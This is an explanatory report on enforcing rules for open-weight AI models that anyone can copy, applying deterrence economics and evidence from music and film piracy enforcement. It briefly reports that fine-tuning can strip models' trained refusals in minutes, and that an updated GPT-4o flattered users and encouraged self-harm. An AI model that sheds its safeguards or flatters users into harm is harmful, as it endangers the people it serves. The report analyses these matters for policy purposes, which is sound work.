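# Enforcing rules on AI models that can be copied

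## What makes an AI model easy to copy, and what rules apply to it?

A trained artificial intelligence (AI) model is a set of computer files, and anyone who has the files can copy them as easily as a film or a spreadsheet. Copying a model takes as long as a download, even if training it took the developer months of work and a great deal of computing power. Governments and developers still want to enforce rules on which models a company may publish, who may host them, what people may do with them and who has to pay. Lawmakers faced much the same problem earlier with pirated music and encryption software.

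### Weights, hosts and hubs

The files consist mostly of *weights*, the numbers a model learned in training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on how developers release models, describes weights as the parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, turns text into numbers, runs them through layers of arithmetic with the weights, and predicts the text that should follow. The software that does this arithmetic is free and widely available, so anyone who has the weights can run the model on any machine with enough memory, without asking the developer.

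In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the 2.8 trillion weights of its model Kimi K3. The files total 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), small enough to fit on one consumer hard drive. A model of that size needs expensive hardware to run, but not to store or share.

Kimi K3 is an *open-weight model*, meaning that anyone may download its weights. People often call such models "open source", but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, avoids the term because most developers keep back the training data and the training process. The legal scholars Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness*, reject the whole division into open and closed, since a developer can release or withhold each component separately. That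 is a fair point about policy in general, but the weights matter most for enforcement, because publishing them gives strangers a working model.

A *hosted model* stays on its provider's servers. Users send it requests over the internet and receive answers, and they never touch the files.

People publish and download many open-weight models on websites called *model hubs*. The best known is Hugging Face, which has more than 3 million models and 18 million users, according to Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026). A large share of the uploads are *derivatives*, models made by changing another model's weights. People usually make them by *fine-tuning*, which means training a model further on a modest set of examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. A clinic might fine-tune a model on medical notes, or a university on a language that the developer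 neglected. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained refusal to help with dangerous requests. Dozens of examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current protections, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already done this to thousands of text models.

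Users also make *compressed copies*, which store the weights as less precise numbers (quantisation). A model with 65 billion weights fills about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and about 33 gigabytes at half a byte. The smaller copy runs on cheaper machines but loses some quality. Though it behaves almost the same as the original, its files no longer match the original's byte for byte, which makes forbidden copies harder to find.

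### Three ways a model spreads

Most open-weight models are public because their developers chose to publish them. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and Casper and colleagues put its downloads from Hugging Face at over 3 million a month. Nobel and colleagues cite an estimate that published models trail the best hosted ones by three months, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives "several months", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says less than a year. If any of these estimates is right, an ability that only hosted models have today will probably be available in a downloadable model within about a year.

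A developer can also release a model on purpose and later want to withdraw it. In 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2 and withdrew it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*.

Leaks and thefts spread weights against the developer's wishes. The standard example is LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023. Meta gave the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. A week after the announcement, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The link led to a torrent, which lets users share pieces of a file directly with one another, so there was no central server to shut down. LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights,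 and the leak made it the most powerful language model available to the public, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

Meta tried to remove copies hosted on websites. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face to remove several, and Hugging Face complied. In *Legal issue(s)*, on another Hugging Face page, the staff member osanseviero announced a takedown request from Meta and invited both sides to argue the matter in public. On 20 March Meta (2023) sent a copyright notice to GitHub, the main website for sharing code, against llama-dl, a project containing a script that fetched the weights from elsewhere. Because Meta alleged that most of the project's copies infringed to the same extent, GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories, but this did not affect the torrents.

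In June, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) still described LLaMA's availability as "unrestrained" and asked Meta what it had done to track the copies. Meta had stood by its release strategy, and Fortune (2023) reported that the company would not give up open research. In July it released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. Meta therefore had little reason to keep pursuing the copies. This makes the episode weak evidence about what a determined owner could have achieved, but much better evidence about how fast a model can spread. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position of all, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

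*Distillation* copies a model's abilities without copying its weights. Someone sends a hosted model a large number of questions and trains a second model to produce answers like the ones it gives. Within weeks of the LLaMA release, researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest LLaMA model on text from an OpenAI model and got comparable performance on many instructions at modest cost. The result, Alpaca, was both a derivative of Meta's model and a distillation of OpenAI's. American developers have since accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their models on a large scale. A provider can watch for suspicious customers and close their accounts, but a search for stolen weights will not find the finished copy, because it contains none of the provider's files.

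### What a developer cannot undo

A company that hosts its model can monitor its use, limit or cut off users, tighten the safeguards and withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists these powers and notes that the developer loses them all over downloaded copies. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users and encouraged self-harm. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made people switch to it.

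The developer of an open-weight model cannot switch it off, because it runs on other people's machines. The developer cannot patch the copies either, because each user decides whether to install a fix, and a user who likes the flaw will keep it. The developer also does not see what anyone does with the model, so it cannot spot a pattern of abuse or trace a particular misuse to a person. Deleting the download page does not remove existing copies.

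The skill needed to remove a model's safeguards offers less protection than it seems to. Removing them from a very large model may take a professional team, but Tse and colleagues observe that such a team can publish the modified model, and ordinary users then need only download it.

Researchers have removed safeguards by fine-tuning hosted models as well as open ones, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) therefore argues that restricting open weights misses the deeper problem. This is a good reason to worry about hosted models that offer fine-tuning, but OpenAI can delete the altered GPT-3.5 Turbo from its servers and close the customer's account, whereas a developer can't recall a model once its weights are published.

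Some measures still help after a model is released. The UK AI Security Institute notes that halting downloads slows the spread, and that a developer can make a bad model obsolete sooner by offering a safer replacement. The first LLaMA is probably an example of the second effect, since its files are still available but hardly anyone has a reason to prefer them to a newer model.

### Four kinds of rule

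*Conditions on release* are requirements a developer must meet before it publishes a model's weights. Many are still voluntary. In December 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek set its own conditions for opening the weights of its most capable models (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). Tse and colleagues propose that developers sort models by risk to decide whether to publish them in full, release them in stages or to restricted groups, or hold them back. They cite GLM-5.3, which Z.AI first gave to vetted security partners to test. Z.AI then widened access, and published the weights only after it had finished its safety evaluations.

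A legislature can turn such conditions into law, but it can also write them so that no open-weight developer could comply. Nobel and colleagues read California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, as an example. After releasing a model, developers would have had duties that they cannot carry out on copies they do not control.

*Bans on particular models* make it unlawful to publish, host or possess a given model or class of models, whoever made it. A ban might cover only an image generator altered to produce child abuse images, or every open-weight model above some level of ability. Anthropic and Nvidia oppose the broad version (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026), and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement it. Export controls, which restrict what may leave a country, are a partial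 ban. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks they can still work after a model is published if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

*Limits on use* forbid certain acts, such as fraud, writing malware for an attack, or making sexual images of children, rather than restricting the model itself. Most of these acts are crimes whatever tool the offender used, so a prosecutor doesn't have to prove which model was involved. The drawback is that the police usually get involved only after the harm is done, and they have to find the person responsible.

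*Licence terms* are conditions that the owner sets and enforces through contract and copyright. In 2023 no court had decided whether copyright covers weights, so Meta's notices rested on an untested claim. The licence for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* lets anyone use, change and sell the model. But a company that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than 20 million dollars over twelve months, must first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both terms. The licence's only requirement on harmful uses is that users obey the law. Willison found seven providers already selling access to K3 through one marketplace on the day the weights came out. Moonshot's strictest term is aimed at companies of this sort, which it can find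 because they advertise and send invoices.

Each kind of rule reaches the five main parties differently:

| Rule | Developer | Model hub | Cloud company | Business user | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on release | Must comply before publishing | Can refuse models that lack the required tests | Can ask questions before renting out computing power for training | Must comply if it publishes a derivative | Same duty, but hard to find |
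| Ban on a model | Must not publish it | Must remove copies | Must not offer it to customers | Must not use it | Must not keep or share it; few get caught |
| Limits on use | Can train the model to refuse | Can remove models that people built for a crime | Can cut off an offending customer | Liable and usually traceable | Liable; police work back from the harm |
| Licence terms | Enforces them as owner | Removes copies when the owner complains | Must sign or pay if it sells access | Must pay or give credit above a threshold | Often exempt, seldom worth suing |

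The parties increase in number and become harder to find from left to right. At most a few dozen companies can train a model near the frontier, while Hugging Face alone has 18 million users.

### Fewer violations or none

Whether enforcement has succeeded depends on whether the aim was to make violations rarer or to eliminate them. Eliminating them is much harder than reducing them when the good is one that anyone can copy at home.

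Making violations rarer is a sensible aim when each one does separate harm. Altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse images, according to Casper and colleagues. A measure that prevents half of these images prevents roughly half the harm, even though the models remain in circulation and some offenders will never be taken to court. The same reasoning applies to scams, fake nude pictures of classmates and unpaid licence fees.

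A model that could help someone kill a great many people is different, because one copy might be enough. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a test of the practical, unwritten knowledge needed for laboratory work in biology, which OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b. The open model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed one, and the top models came within five points of the company's estimate for human experts. Doing well on a test is far from producing a weapon, but by August 2025 the gap between open and closed models on this kind of knowledge was small, and both have improved since.

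Suppose *n* people hold a dangerous model and each has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe with it, independently of the others. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a thousand holders and *p* at one in a hundred, a catastrophe is almost certain. Removing 90 percent of the copies, which would be a major success against film piracy, still leaves a 63 percent chance. If *p* is only one in 100,000, the same removal cuts the chance from about 1 percent to 0.1 percent, so removing copies can be well worthwhile when the danger from each is tiny. But these figures assume that enforcement removes copies at random. Takedowns mostly stop people who were casually curious, and the few who want a catastrophe are the most likely to keep looking.

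The case for allowing no violations also weakens over time. Tse and colleagues argue that a release adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. So once one model with a dangerous ability is public, keeping an equally capable model off the hubs prevents very little harm.

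## How can a law work when most violations go unpunished?

Ordinary criminal law has never punished most offenders. For every hundred murders, rapes, robberies, serious assaults, burglaries, larcenies and car thefts that American police knew of in 1960, courts convicted about 15 people, and fewer than three went to a state or federal prison. These figures come from *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of the 1968 essay in which the economist Gary Becker set out the modern theory of deterrence. Catching and imprisoning people costs money, and past some point it costs more than the crimes do, so Becker did not treat the other 85 as a failure. He asked "how many offenses should be permitted and how many offenders should go unpunished".

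### What a threat is worth

Becker assumed that people break a law when they expect to gain more that way than by obeying it. If a violation brings a gain *g*, the chance of punishment is *p* and the penalty is *f*, the threat deters when

*p* × *f* > *g*

The left-hand side is the *expected penalty*. Suppose someone can save $200 by downloading a pirated program. If the chance of punishment is 1 in 10,000, the penalty has to be more than $2 million for the expected penalty to exceed the savings. If the chance is 1 in 50, the penalty only has to be more than $10,000.

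This simple version assumes a person is indifferent to risk, and so minds a 1-in-50 chance of losing $10,000 exactly as much as a certain loss of $200. Becker's full version replaces dollars with the satisfaction they bring, so it takes a smaller penalty to deter a cautious person than a gambler. In practice, *p* is whatever the offender believes it to be, which may be far from the true figure.

*The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Shavell and Polinsky, 2000) surveys the standard theory, in which the ideal fine is the harm divided by *p*, the probability of being caught. If a violation does $50 of harm and the state catches one violator in 50, the fine should be $2,500. Violators then pay for the damage on average, and anyone who gains more than $50 will still go ahead. Under the theory this is a good outcome, because the offender's gain counts as a gain to society. Stigler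 (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, doubted that any society puts a positive value on what a murderer or an arsonist gains from the crime. The standard calculation makes good sense for an unpaid licence fee, but Stigler's objection seems right for murder and for sexual images of children, where the penalty has to outweigh the gain however small the measurable harm.

### Why enormous penalties do not make up for rare detection

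In theory, a state can enforce any law cheaply by punishing a few offenders severely. If it halves the chance of punishment and doubles the penalty, the expected penalty stays the same and it spends less on police. Becker concluded that if offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and ruin the few who are caught. English-speaking countries leaned towards this in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, when punishments were severe and capture was unlikely. The policy is politically attractive because everyone notices the saving on police, while the drawbacks take longer to appear.

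Large fines have a drawback, which is that no court can collect more than the offender has. Someone with $20,000 in savings loses the same amount whether the fine is $20,000 or $2 million. To outweigh a $200 gain for this person, the chance of a fine has to be above 1 in 100, whatever maximum the law sets. Prison can punish people who have no money, but the state has to pay for guards and buildings, whereas a fine brings in revenue.

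Very high penalties for small offences also remove the reason to stop at a small offence. Economists call this reason *marginal deterrence*. In Stigler's example, a thief who will lose a hand for taking five dollars may as well take $5,000. Similarly, if a country punished downloading a forbidden model as harshly as publishing it to thousands of people, someone who had already downloaded it would face no harsher penalty for publishing it, only a higher chance of getting caught.

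Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very high, in which case raising the punishment (*f*) lowers the probability of conviction (*p*). English courts seldom carried out the death penalty for lesser crimes, even when the law allowed it. Courts may be reluctant partly because they fear punishing the wrong person. Every real system convicts some innocent people, and Stigler pointed out that this encourages crime, because obeying the law no longer keeps a person safe. An agency that traces file sharers by internet address will sometimes accuse the wrong member of a household. Someone can later correct a mistaken $500 penalty, but a $2 million penalty can ruin the family.

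*Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), the US National Institute of Justice's summary of a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, calls the certainty of being caught a "vastly more powerful deterrent" to crime than the punishment. It adds that even draconian punishment deters poorly if criminals think they are unlikely to be caught.

Two studies of street crime suggest that a visible police presence can deter more crime than longer sentences do. David Lee and Justin McCrary, in *The Deterrence Effect of Prison* (2009), followed arrests in Florida around offenders' eighteenth birthdays, when they pass from juvenile to adult courts and face much longer sentences. Offending hardly fell. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky, in *Do Police Reduce Crime?* (2004), studied car theft in Buenos Aires after a terrorist bombed a Jewish centre there in 1994 and the government posted police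 outside Jewish institutions across the city. Theft fell by about three quarters on the guarded blocks but hardly changed a block or two away, where the penalty was the same.

Nagin refined the finding in a later chapter, *Deterrence*: the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. If that carries over to copying, a mild consequence that nearly always comes, such as a warning the next day or a closed account, may deter people more than a rare lawsuit. It may not carry over fully, because a car thief can see a police officer on the corner, but someone downloading a file at home sees nobody. An agency would therefore have to tell people that it had noticed them.

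### Choosing whom to pursue

An agency with a fixed budget can raise the chance of punishment for some violators by leaving others alone. This is called *selective enforcement*. For example, an agency might be able to bring 1,000 cases a year against a million people who download forbidden files, each gaining $200, and the 100 large redistributors who supply them, each earning $50,000. The table compares two ways to allocate those cases.

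| | Downloader's chance of punishment | Penalty needed for a downloader | Redistributor's chance of punishment | Penalty needed for a redistributor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases drawn at random from all violators | 0.1% | $200,000 | 0.1% | $50 million |
| One case for each redistributor, the other 900 for downloaders | 0.09% | $222,000 | Near 100% | A little over $50,000 |

Pursuing every redistributor barely weakens the deterrent for downloaders, who already had little to fear. It lowers the penalty needed to deter a redistributor from an absurd figure to one a court might impose and the offender might be able to pay. It also cuts downloaders off from their main suppliers.

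The example assumes that the agency can find the redistributors and bring them to court, which it can't do if they hide their names or live abroad. Still, people who offend on a large scale are usually easier to catch because, as Stigler pointed out, the risk builds up with each offence. If each upload has a 1 percent chance of being detected, someone who uploads 300 files has a 95 percent chance of being detected at least once. In practice, the chance rises after each arrest because the agency learns the offender's habits.

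Stigler complained that agencies often collect numerous easy cases to improve their annual reports, when they should go after frequent violators and those who do the most damage. Enforcement should aim to minimize the total of harm and enforcement cost. In fiscal 1967 the Secret Service spent perhaps half of its $17 million budget on suppressing counterfeit money, while the American public lost about $1.66 million to it. The spending may still have been worthwhile, because the losses might have been far larger without the agency. Stigler's test was whether one more dollar of enforcement, less the fines it brought in, would save the public at least a dollar.

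The chance of punishment also depends on how many other people are breaking the law. Mark Kleiman, a scholar of drug and crime policy, built much of *When Brute Force Fails* (2009) on this point. With the same 1,000 cases, a gain of $200 and a penalty of $10,000, deterrence needs a chance of punishment above 2 percent. If a million people already copy the file, the chance is 0.1 percent and each of them has reason to carry on, but if only 20,000 do, it is 5 percent and each has reason to stop. The tipping point is 50,000 violators, so it is much easier to keep a new prohibition in force than to restore one that everybody ignores. Kleiman advised an overwhelmed agency to threaten one group credibly until it complied, and then move most of the cases to the next. This works only if the people in each group know that they are next.

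Some violations may be better left alone even when the agency or owner could afford to pursue them. In *Tolerated Use* (2008), the legal scholar Tim Wu examined copyright infringement that the owner knows about but does nothing to stop. Suing may cost more than it brings in, or the owner may want its customers' goodwill. Sometimes the copying helps sell the original, as a fan site can for a television series. Waiting also lets the owner find out which uses do harm before acting against any. Stigler saw a similar advantage in public law. He argued that when people no longer care much about a rule, a legislature can cut the budget for enforcing it, and restore it later, more easily than it can rewrite the statute.

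A law that nearly everyone breaks allows an official to pick the person first and the offence afterwards. *American Lawbreaking* (2007), Wu's series for Slate, describes a game that federal prosecutors in Manhattan used to play. Someone named a celebrity, such as Mother Teresa, and the junior prosecutors had to find a plausible crime to charge. In the 1880s San Francisco required a permit for laundries in wooden buildings. The city refused permits to about 200 Chinese owners and granted them to all but one of about 80 non-Chinese owners. The Supreme Court ruled in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886) that enforcing a neutral law in this way was unconstitutional. Few defendants have won on such grounds since, because they must prove that the prosecutor discriminated on purpose.

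A government could enforce a widely ignored rule on AI models selectively, against a critic or a foreign competitor. An agency can reduce this danger by publishing its enforcement criteria in advance, such as how many people downloaded the file, how much the uploader earned, and whether the uploader ignored a warning. A legislature or a model's owner can go further and exempt small users in the rule itself, as Moonshot AI did with the revenue thresholds in its Kimi K3 licence. Small users are then acting within the rule and no longer depend on an official's leniency.

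### Gatekeepers

Violators often depend on someone who has no part in the violation. A pirate site needs a host and a payment processor, and a person who wants a prescription drug needs a pharmacist. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, used the term *gatekeeper liability* for holding such parties responsible for misconduct they could have disrupted by withholding cooperation. Traditional gatekeepers include the accountants and lawyers of companies that commit fraud.

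A gatekeeper changes the arithmetic of deterrence by adding a cost *c*, in money, time or trouble, to the violation itself. The condition becomes

*p* × *f* + *c* > *g*

Everyone who attempts the violation bears *c*, the trouble of carrying it out, including people no agency will ever catch. If a host's refusal to carry a file adds the equivalent of $30 in trouble to getting it, that deters a downloader as much as a $30,000 fine with a 0.1 percent chance of being imposed.

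*A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers* (Laidlaw, 2010) observes that gatekeepers may also have information, resources or authority that the government lacks, and that they usually don't profit from the misconduct. They can also be easier to sue. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) reviews the related case of employers who are liable for damage their employees cause. A worker who cannot pay for the damage has too little reason to be careful, but a solvent employer who must pay will supervise the worker.

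Kraakman's article set four conditions for gatekeeper liability. The misconduct must be serious, and penalties on the wrongdoers must be unable to deter it. Gatekeepers must lack enough reason of their own to step in. They must be able to stop the misconduct reliably, whatever alternatives the market offers the wrongdoer. Finally, the law must be able to get them to detect it at a reasonable cost.

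Holding gatekeepers liable often works less well online, because violators can go elsewhere. A patient whom one pharmacist turns away will get the same answer from the next, because the same law binds them all. But someone whose file is refused by one website can try another website or another country. Enforcement then produces *displacement*, in which violators move to a different site, supplier or method. Liability therefore works best on gatekeepers that are few and hard to replace. In a message that McCullagh (2005, *How to regulate the Net?*) forwarded to a mailing list, Seth Belzley said that he and Ronald Mann thought payment companies were likely to be the most effective gatekeepers against certain illegal conduct online.

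A company that becomes liable for whatever it finds may prefer not to look. Kraakman credits this argument to the legal scholar Jennifer Arlen, who made it about employers. Monitoring helps a firm prevent misconduct, but it also produces evidence that can be used to convict it. A website that scans its files is in much the same position. The law could punish only companies that fail to take reasonable steps, or it could keep courts from using the results of an honest search against the company that made it. The European Union's 2000 directive on electronic commerce takes a middle course called notice and takedown, under which a host risks liability if it learns of illegal material and leaves it up.

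A host that risks a lawsuit by keeping a file but risks nothing by deleting it will also delete lawful files. Laidlaw criticises the older theory for treating users only as possible wrongdoers and paying little attention to their rights. Private companies also don't owe the public the fairness that courts do. Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* studies regulators that make firms inspect and punish their business partners. This is a promising tool for regulators with small budgets, but a badly designed version creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". Part of the remedy is to give a reason for each removal, allow appeals, and penalise false complaints.

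The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (2017) goes further and calls gatekeeper liability "difficult if not impossible to justify" to sceptical policymakers, because it has to deter wrongdoing more cheaply than suing the wrongdoers directly. This argument is strong for corporate fraud, where the wrongdoer is often a company with an address and a bank account. It is much weaker when the wrongdoers are a million anonymous downloaders, because suing them achieves so little.

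### One copy for everyone

Punishing only some violators may not be enough if a single violator can supply the whole world. Peter Biddle, Paul England, Marcus Peinado and Bryan Willman, engineers at Microsoft, made that case in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution* (2002). By "darknet" they meant any way people share copies, including handing discs to friends. They assumed that some users of any widely sold work will get it in a form they can copy, that people will copy what interests them if they can, and that fast connections link them to one another. One skilled person then has to break a film's copy protection only once, and everyone else can use the result without any skill.

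Biddle and colleagues expected enforcement to change how the darknet is organized without ending it. When courts close a central server, users turn to networks where they exchange files directly. If copyright owners then sue the heaviest sharers, the rest can retreat into private groups of friends. Files still travel between the groups because many people belong to more than one.

An agency would struggle to delete copies of a file as fast as people share them. If everyone who has the file gives it to one new person each day, a single copy becomes more than a million in 20 days. If the agency then deletes 90 percent of them, the sharers replace the loss in less than four days. Even a threat that deters 9,999 of every 10,000 potential uploaders fails to prevent this spread if the remaining one uploads the file.

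But a copy can exist without everyone getting it. Biddle and colleagues argued that copy protection is useless against a perfectly efficient darknet, but that even weak protection works well if sharers form small groups with no contact between them. Real networks fall somewhere in between. They also listed what a darknet needs: ways to add, carry, store, and search for files, and devices on which people can use them. An agency that makes any of these worse raises the cost *c* for everybody.

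The doubling also assumes that everyone shares, and most people don't. *Free Riding on Gnutella* (2000), by Eytan Adar and Bernardo Huberman, found that nearly 70 percent of users on that popular file-sharing network offered no files. The top 1 percent of sharing computers returned nearly half of the responses to searches. If enforcement against such a small group brings the average below one new recipient for each person who has the file, the spread dies out. By the same reasoning, the engineers advised sellers to compete with the darknet on convenience and price, because a buyer who can get a film easily and cheaply has little reason to search for a free copy. Record companies and film studios later tried both lawsuits and cheap legal services.

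Making a forbidden file harder to get deters most people, but it works least well on those who want the file most. If a million people want the file, it might be worth less than $20 to 900,000 of them and more than $10,000 to 1,000. If searching, waiting and the risk of a virus add up to $20 of trouble, the 900,000 give up, but the 1,000 are barely deterred. Stopping the 900,000 is a great success when the file is an app that makes fake nude pictures of classmates, but it may achieve very little when the file is a model that could help build a biological weapon.

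Large AI models need more powerful hardware than songs do. Any phone can play a pirated song, but most people who want to use a model the size of Kimi K3 need a company to run it for them. That company can control access even when the model's files are widely available. People don't need such a company if the model is small enough to run on a laptop, or has been compressed until it is.

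## What did enforcement achieve against music and film piracy?

The enforcement measures that worked against music and film piracy moved a modest share of people to legal services, but none got rid of the pirated files. Since 2003, record companies, film studios and governments have sued users, sent them warnings, closed some websites, blocked others and taken an internet provider to court. Researchers have measured the effects of this enforcement more closely than they have for most other goods that people can copy at home.

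The music industry had good reason to try enforcement. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) notes that worldwide revenue from recorded music fell by half in the ten years after the file-sharing service Napster opened in 1999. But the fall alone doesn't show how much of the loss piracy caused, or whether suing people or blocking websites would recover any of it.

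### Telling an effect from a trend

The great majority of studies find that piracy reduces sales, though a few find no harm. Comparing pirates with other consumers can hide the effect, because people who like music tend both to pirate a lot of it and to buy a lot of it. A survey of 1,500 Dutch consumers, for example, found that pirates bought as many CDs as everyone else, but Danaher, Smith and Telang (2014) note in *Piracy and Copyright Enforcement Mechanisms* that nobody knows how many CDs the pirates would have bought without piracy. They cite the economist Alejandro Zentner, who had similar data on 15,000 Europeans and also found that pirates bought more than others. When he accounted for their taste for music, he found that file sharing reduced the probability of buying it by 30 percent.

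Most research on enforcement uses a method called *difference-in-differences*. It compares the change in a group that the enforcement reached with the change over the same months in a group that it didn't reach:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

If music sales rise by 40 percent in a country with a new law and by 15 percent in its neighbours, the estimated effect of the law is 25 percentage points. Subtracting the neighbours' growth removes the effect of anything that changed sales equally in both, such as Christmas or a new phone. This assumes that sales would have grown at the same rate in both places without the law. Researchers can check whether the growth rates matched before the law, but not whether they would have kept matching.

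### Suing and warning users

The US record industry began suing individual file sharers in September 2003 and had sued more than 30,000 by the time it stopped in 2008. Tens of millions of Americans were sharing files, so a file sharer's chance of being sued over the whole campaign was roughly 1 in 1,000. *Impact of Legal Threats on Online Music Sharing Activity* (Bhattacharjee et al., 2006) tracked more than 2,000 users through the early threats and lawsuits and found that people shared fewer files, but most of the music was still available. The Microsoft engineers' darknet argument implies this result, since the sharers who remain can supply everyone else.

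In April 2009 Sweden made it easier for copyright owners to find out who was behind an internet address and take that person to court. Adermon and Liang, in *Piracy and Music Sales* (2014), compared Sweden with Norway and Finland as a control group. Over the first six months, Swedish internet traffic fell by 16 percent and music sales rose by 36 percent, but cinema and DVD sales did not change significantly. Music sales then returned to normal. Adermon and Liang suspected that the law lost its deterrent effect because the court cases were few and slow. People seem to have overestimated their chance of being caught when the law was new, then lowered their estimate when no one they knew was taken to court.

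France also passed a law in 2009 and built a warning system around it. The system is often called Hadopi, after the agency that first ran it; the media regulator Arcom took over in 2022. Copyright owners report internet addresses they have seen sharing files, and Arcom asks the internet provider to identify the subscriber. The subscriber gets a warning, then a second one by registered letter if there is another offence within six months. If a third offence follows within a year of the second warning, Arcom can refer the case to a prosecutor.

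The best evidence that the system worked comes from sales on Apple's iTunes store. *The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith, Telang and Chen, 2014) compared sales in France with those in five other European countries. Sales of single songs rose about 22 percent more in France than in the other countries, and album sales rose 25 percent more. The rise was largest in heavily pirated genres such as rap, as one would expect if former pirates were buying the music.

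However, the French rise began in the spring of 2009, when the bill was in the news, and the agency sent its first warnings only in October 2010. The publicity may have frightened people, as it apparently did in Sweden, but if so, the iTunes figures are weak evidence of what the warnings did. Two other studies found no benefit. Arnold, Darmon, Dejean and Pénard, in *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (2014), surveyed a representative sample of French internet users and concluded that the law had neither deterred people from piracy nor reduced how much the pirates copied. McKenzie (2017) studied similar laws in six countries and found no rise in cinema revenues. The legal scholar Rebecca Giblin reviewed the schemes of several countries in *Evaluating Graduated Response* (2014) and found remarkably little evidence that they reduced infringement or enlarged the legal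 market.

Arcom (2025) defends the warnings as a costly but unique way to educate people, and points to an 80 percent fall in the use of peer-to-peer networks, where users exchange files directly. That fall is weak evidence that the warnings reduced piracy, because they covered only those networks and users could pirate by other means. *Hadopi law (2009–2026)*, by EDRi, a European digital rights network that opposed the law, argues that users switched to streaming and direct downloads. A quarter of French internet users still watch or listen to something illegally, and the share is fairly stable, according to Satellifacts' *Arcom : derrière la stabilité de la consommation illégale de contenus sur internet* (2026).

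France has dismantled parts of the system, for reasons other than a failure to deter. The original law allowed courts to cut off a repeat offender's internet connection. The government withdrew that penalty in 2013, after courts had imposed it very few times (Kastrenakes, in *France reverses ‘three strikes’ piracy law*). On 30 April 2026 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the decree behind the warnings broke European privacy law. *Protecting copyright from piracy*, by the Conseil d'État, gives two reasons. The decree let Arcom use identity data that internet providers had not stored separately from their other records. It also let Arcom link a person's name for a third time to the works they had pirated, without permission from a court or an independent authority. A list of downloaded films can reveal something as private as a person's sexual orientation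 (Musset, 2026, in *Piratage : le gouvernement laisse traîner une décision de justice*).

Arcom may still send the first two warnings if the internet provider has stored the data properly. Referral to a prosecutor, the step that made the warnings a threat, now needs a new decree. By September the government had not carried out the ruling, and four associations went back to court to make it comply.

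### Closing sites and removing files

Enforcement against suppliers has worked better when it removed files than when it removed lists of links to them. Megaupload was a *cyberlocker*, a website that stores files for anyone to download, and it held more than 25 petabytes of mostly pirated material. US authorities shut it down in January 2012. Many other pirate sites had only linked to files on Megaupload, and those links stopped working the same day.

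Megaupload was shut down everywhere at once, so no country could serve as a control group. Danaher and Smith, in *Gone in 60 Seconds* (2014), instead compared countries where many people had used the site with countries where few had. Digital film revenue rose most where Megaupload had been most popular, and they estimated the overall gain for Hollywood films at 6.5 to 8.5 percent. Peukert, Claussen and Kretschmer (2017) found that big films earned more in cinemas after the shutdown but smaller ones earned less, perhaps because small films rely on word of mouth, some of it from people who had seen pirated copies.

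In 2011, police closed Kino.to, a popular German site that collected links to films stored on other servers, which stayed online. Aguiar, Claussen and Peukert, in *Catch Me If You Can* (2018), found that its users moved to other pirate sites, new link sites soon appeared, and legal viewing did not increase. The closure also left the market split among more sites, so the next police operation would have had more targets.

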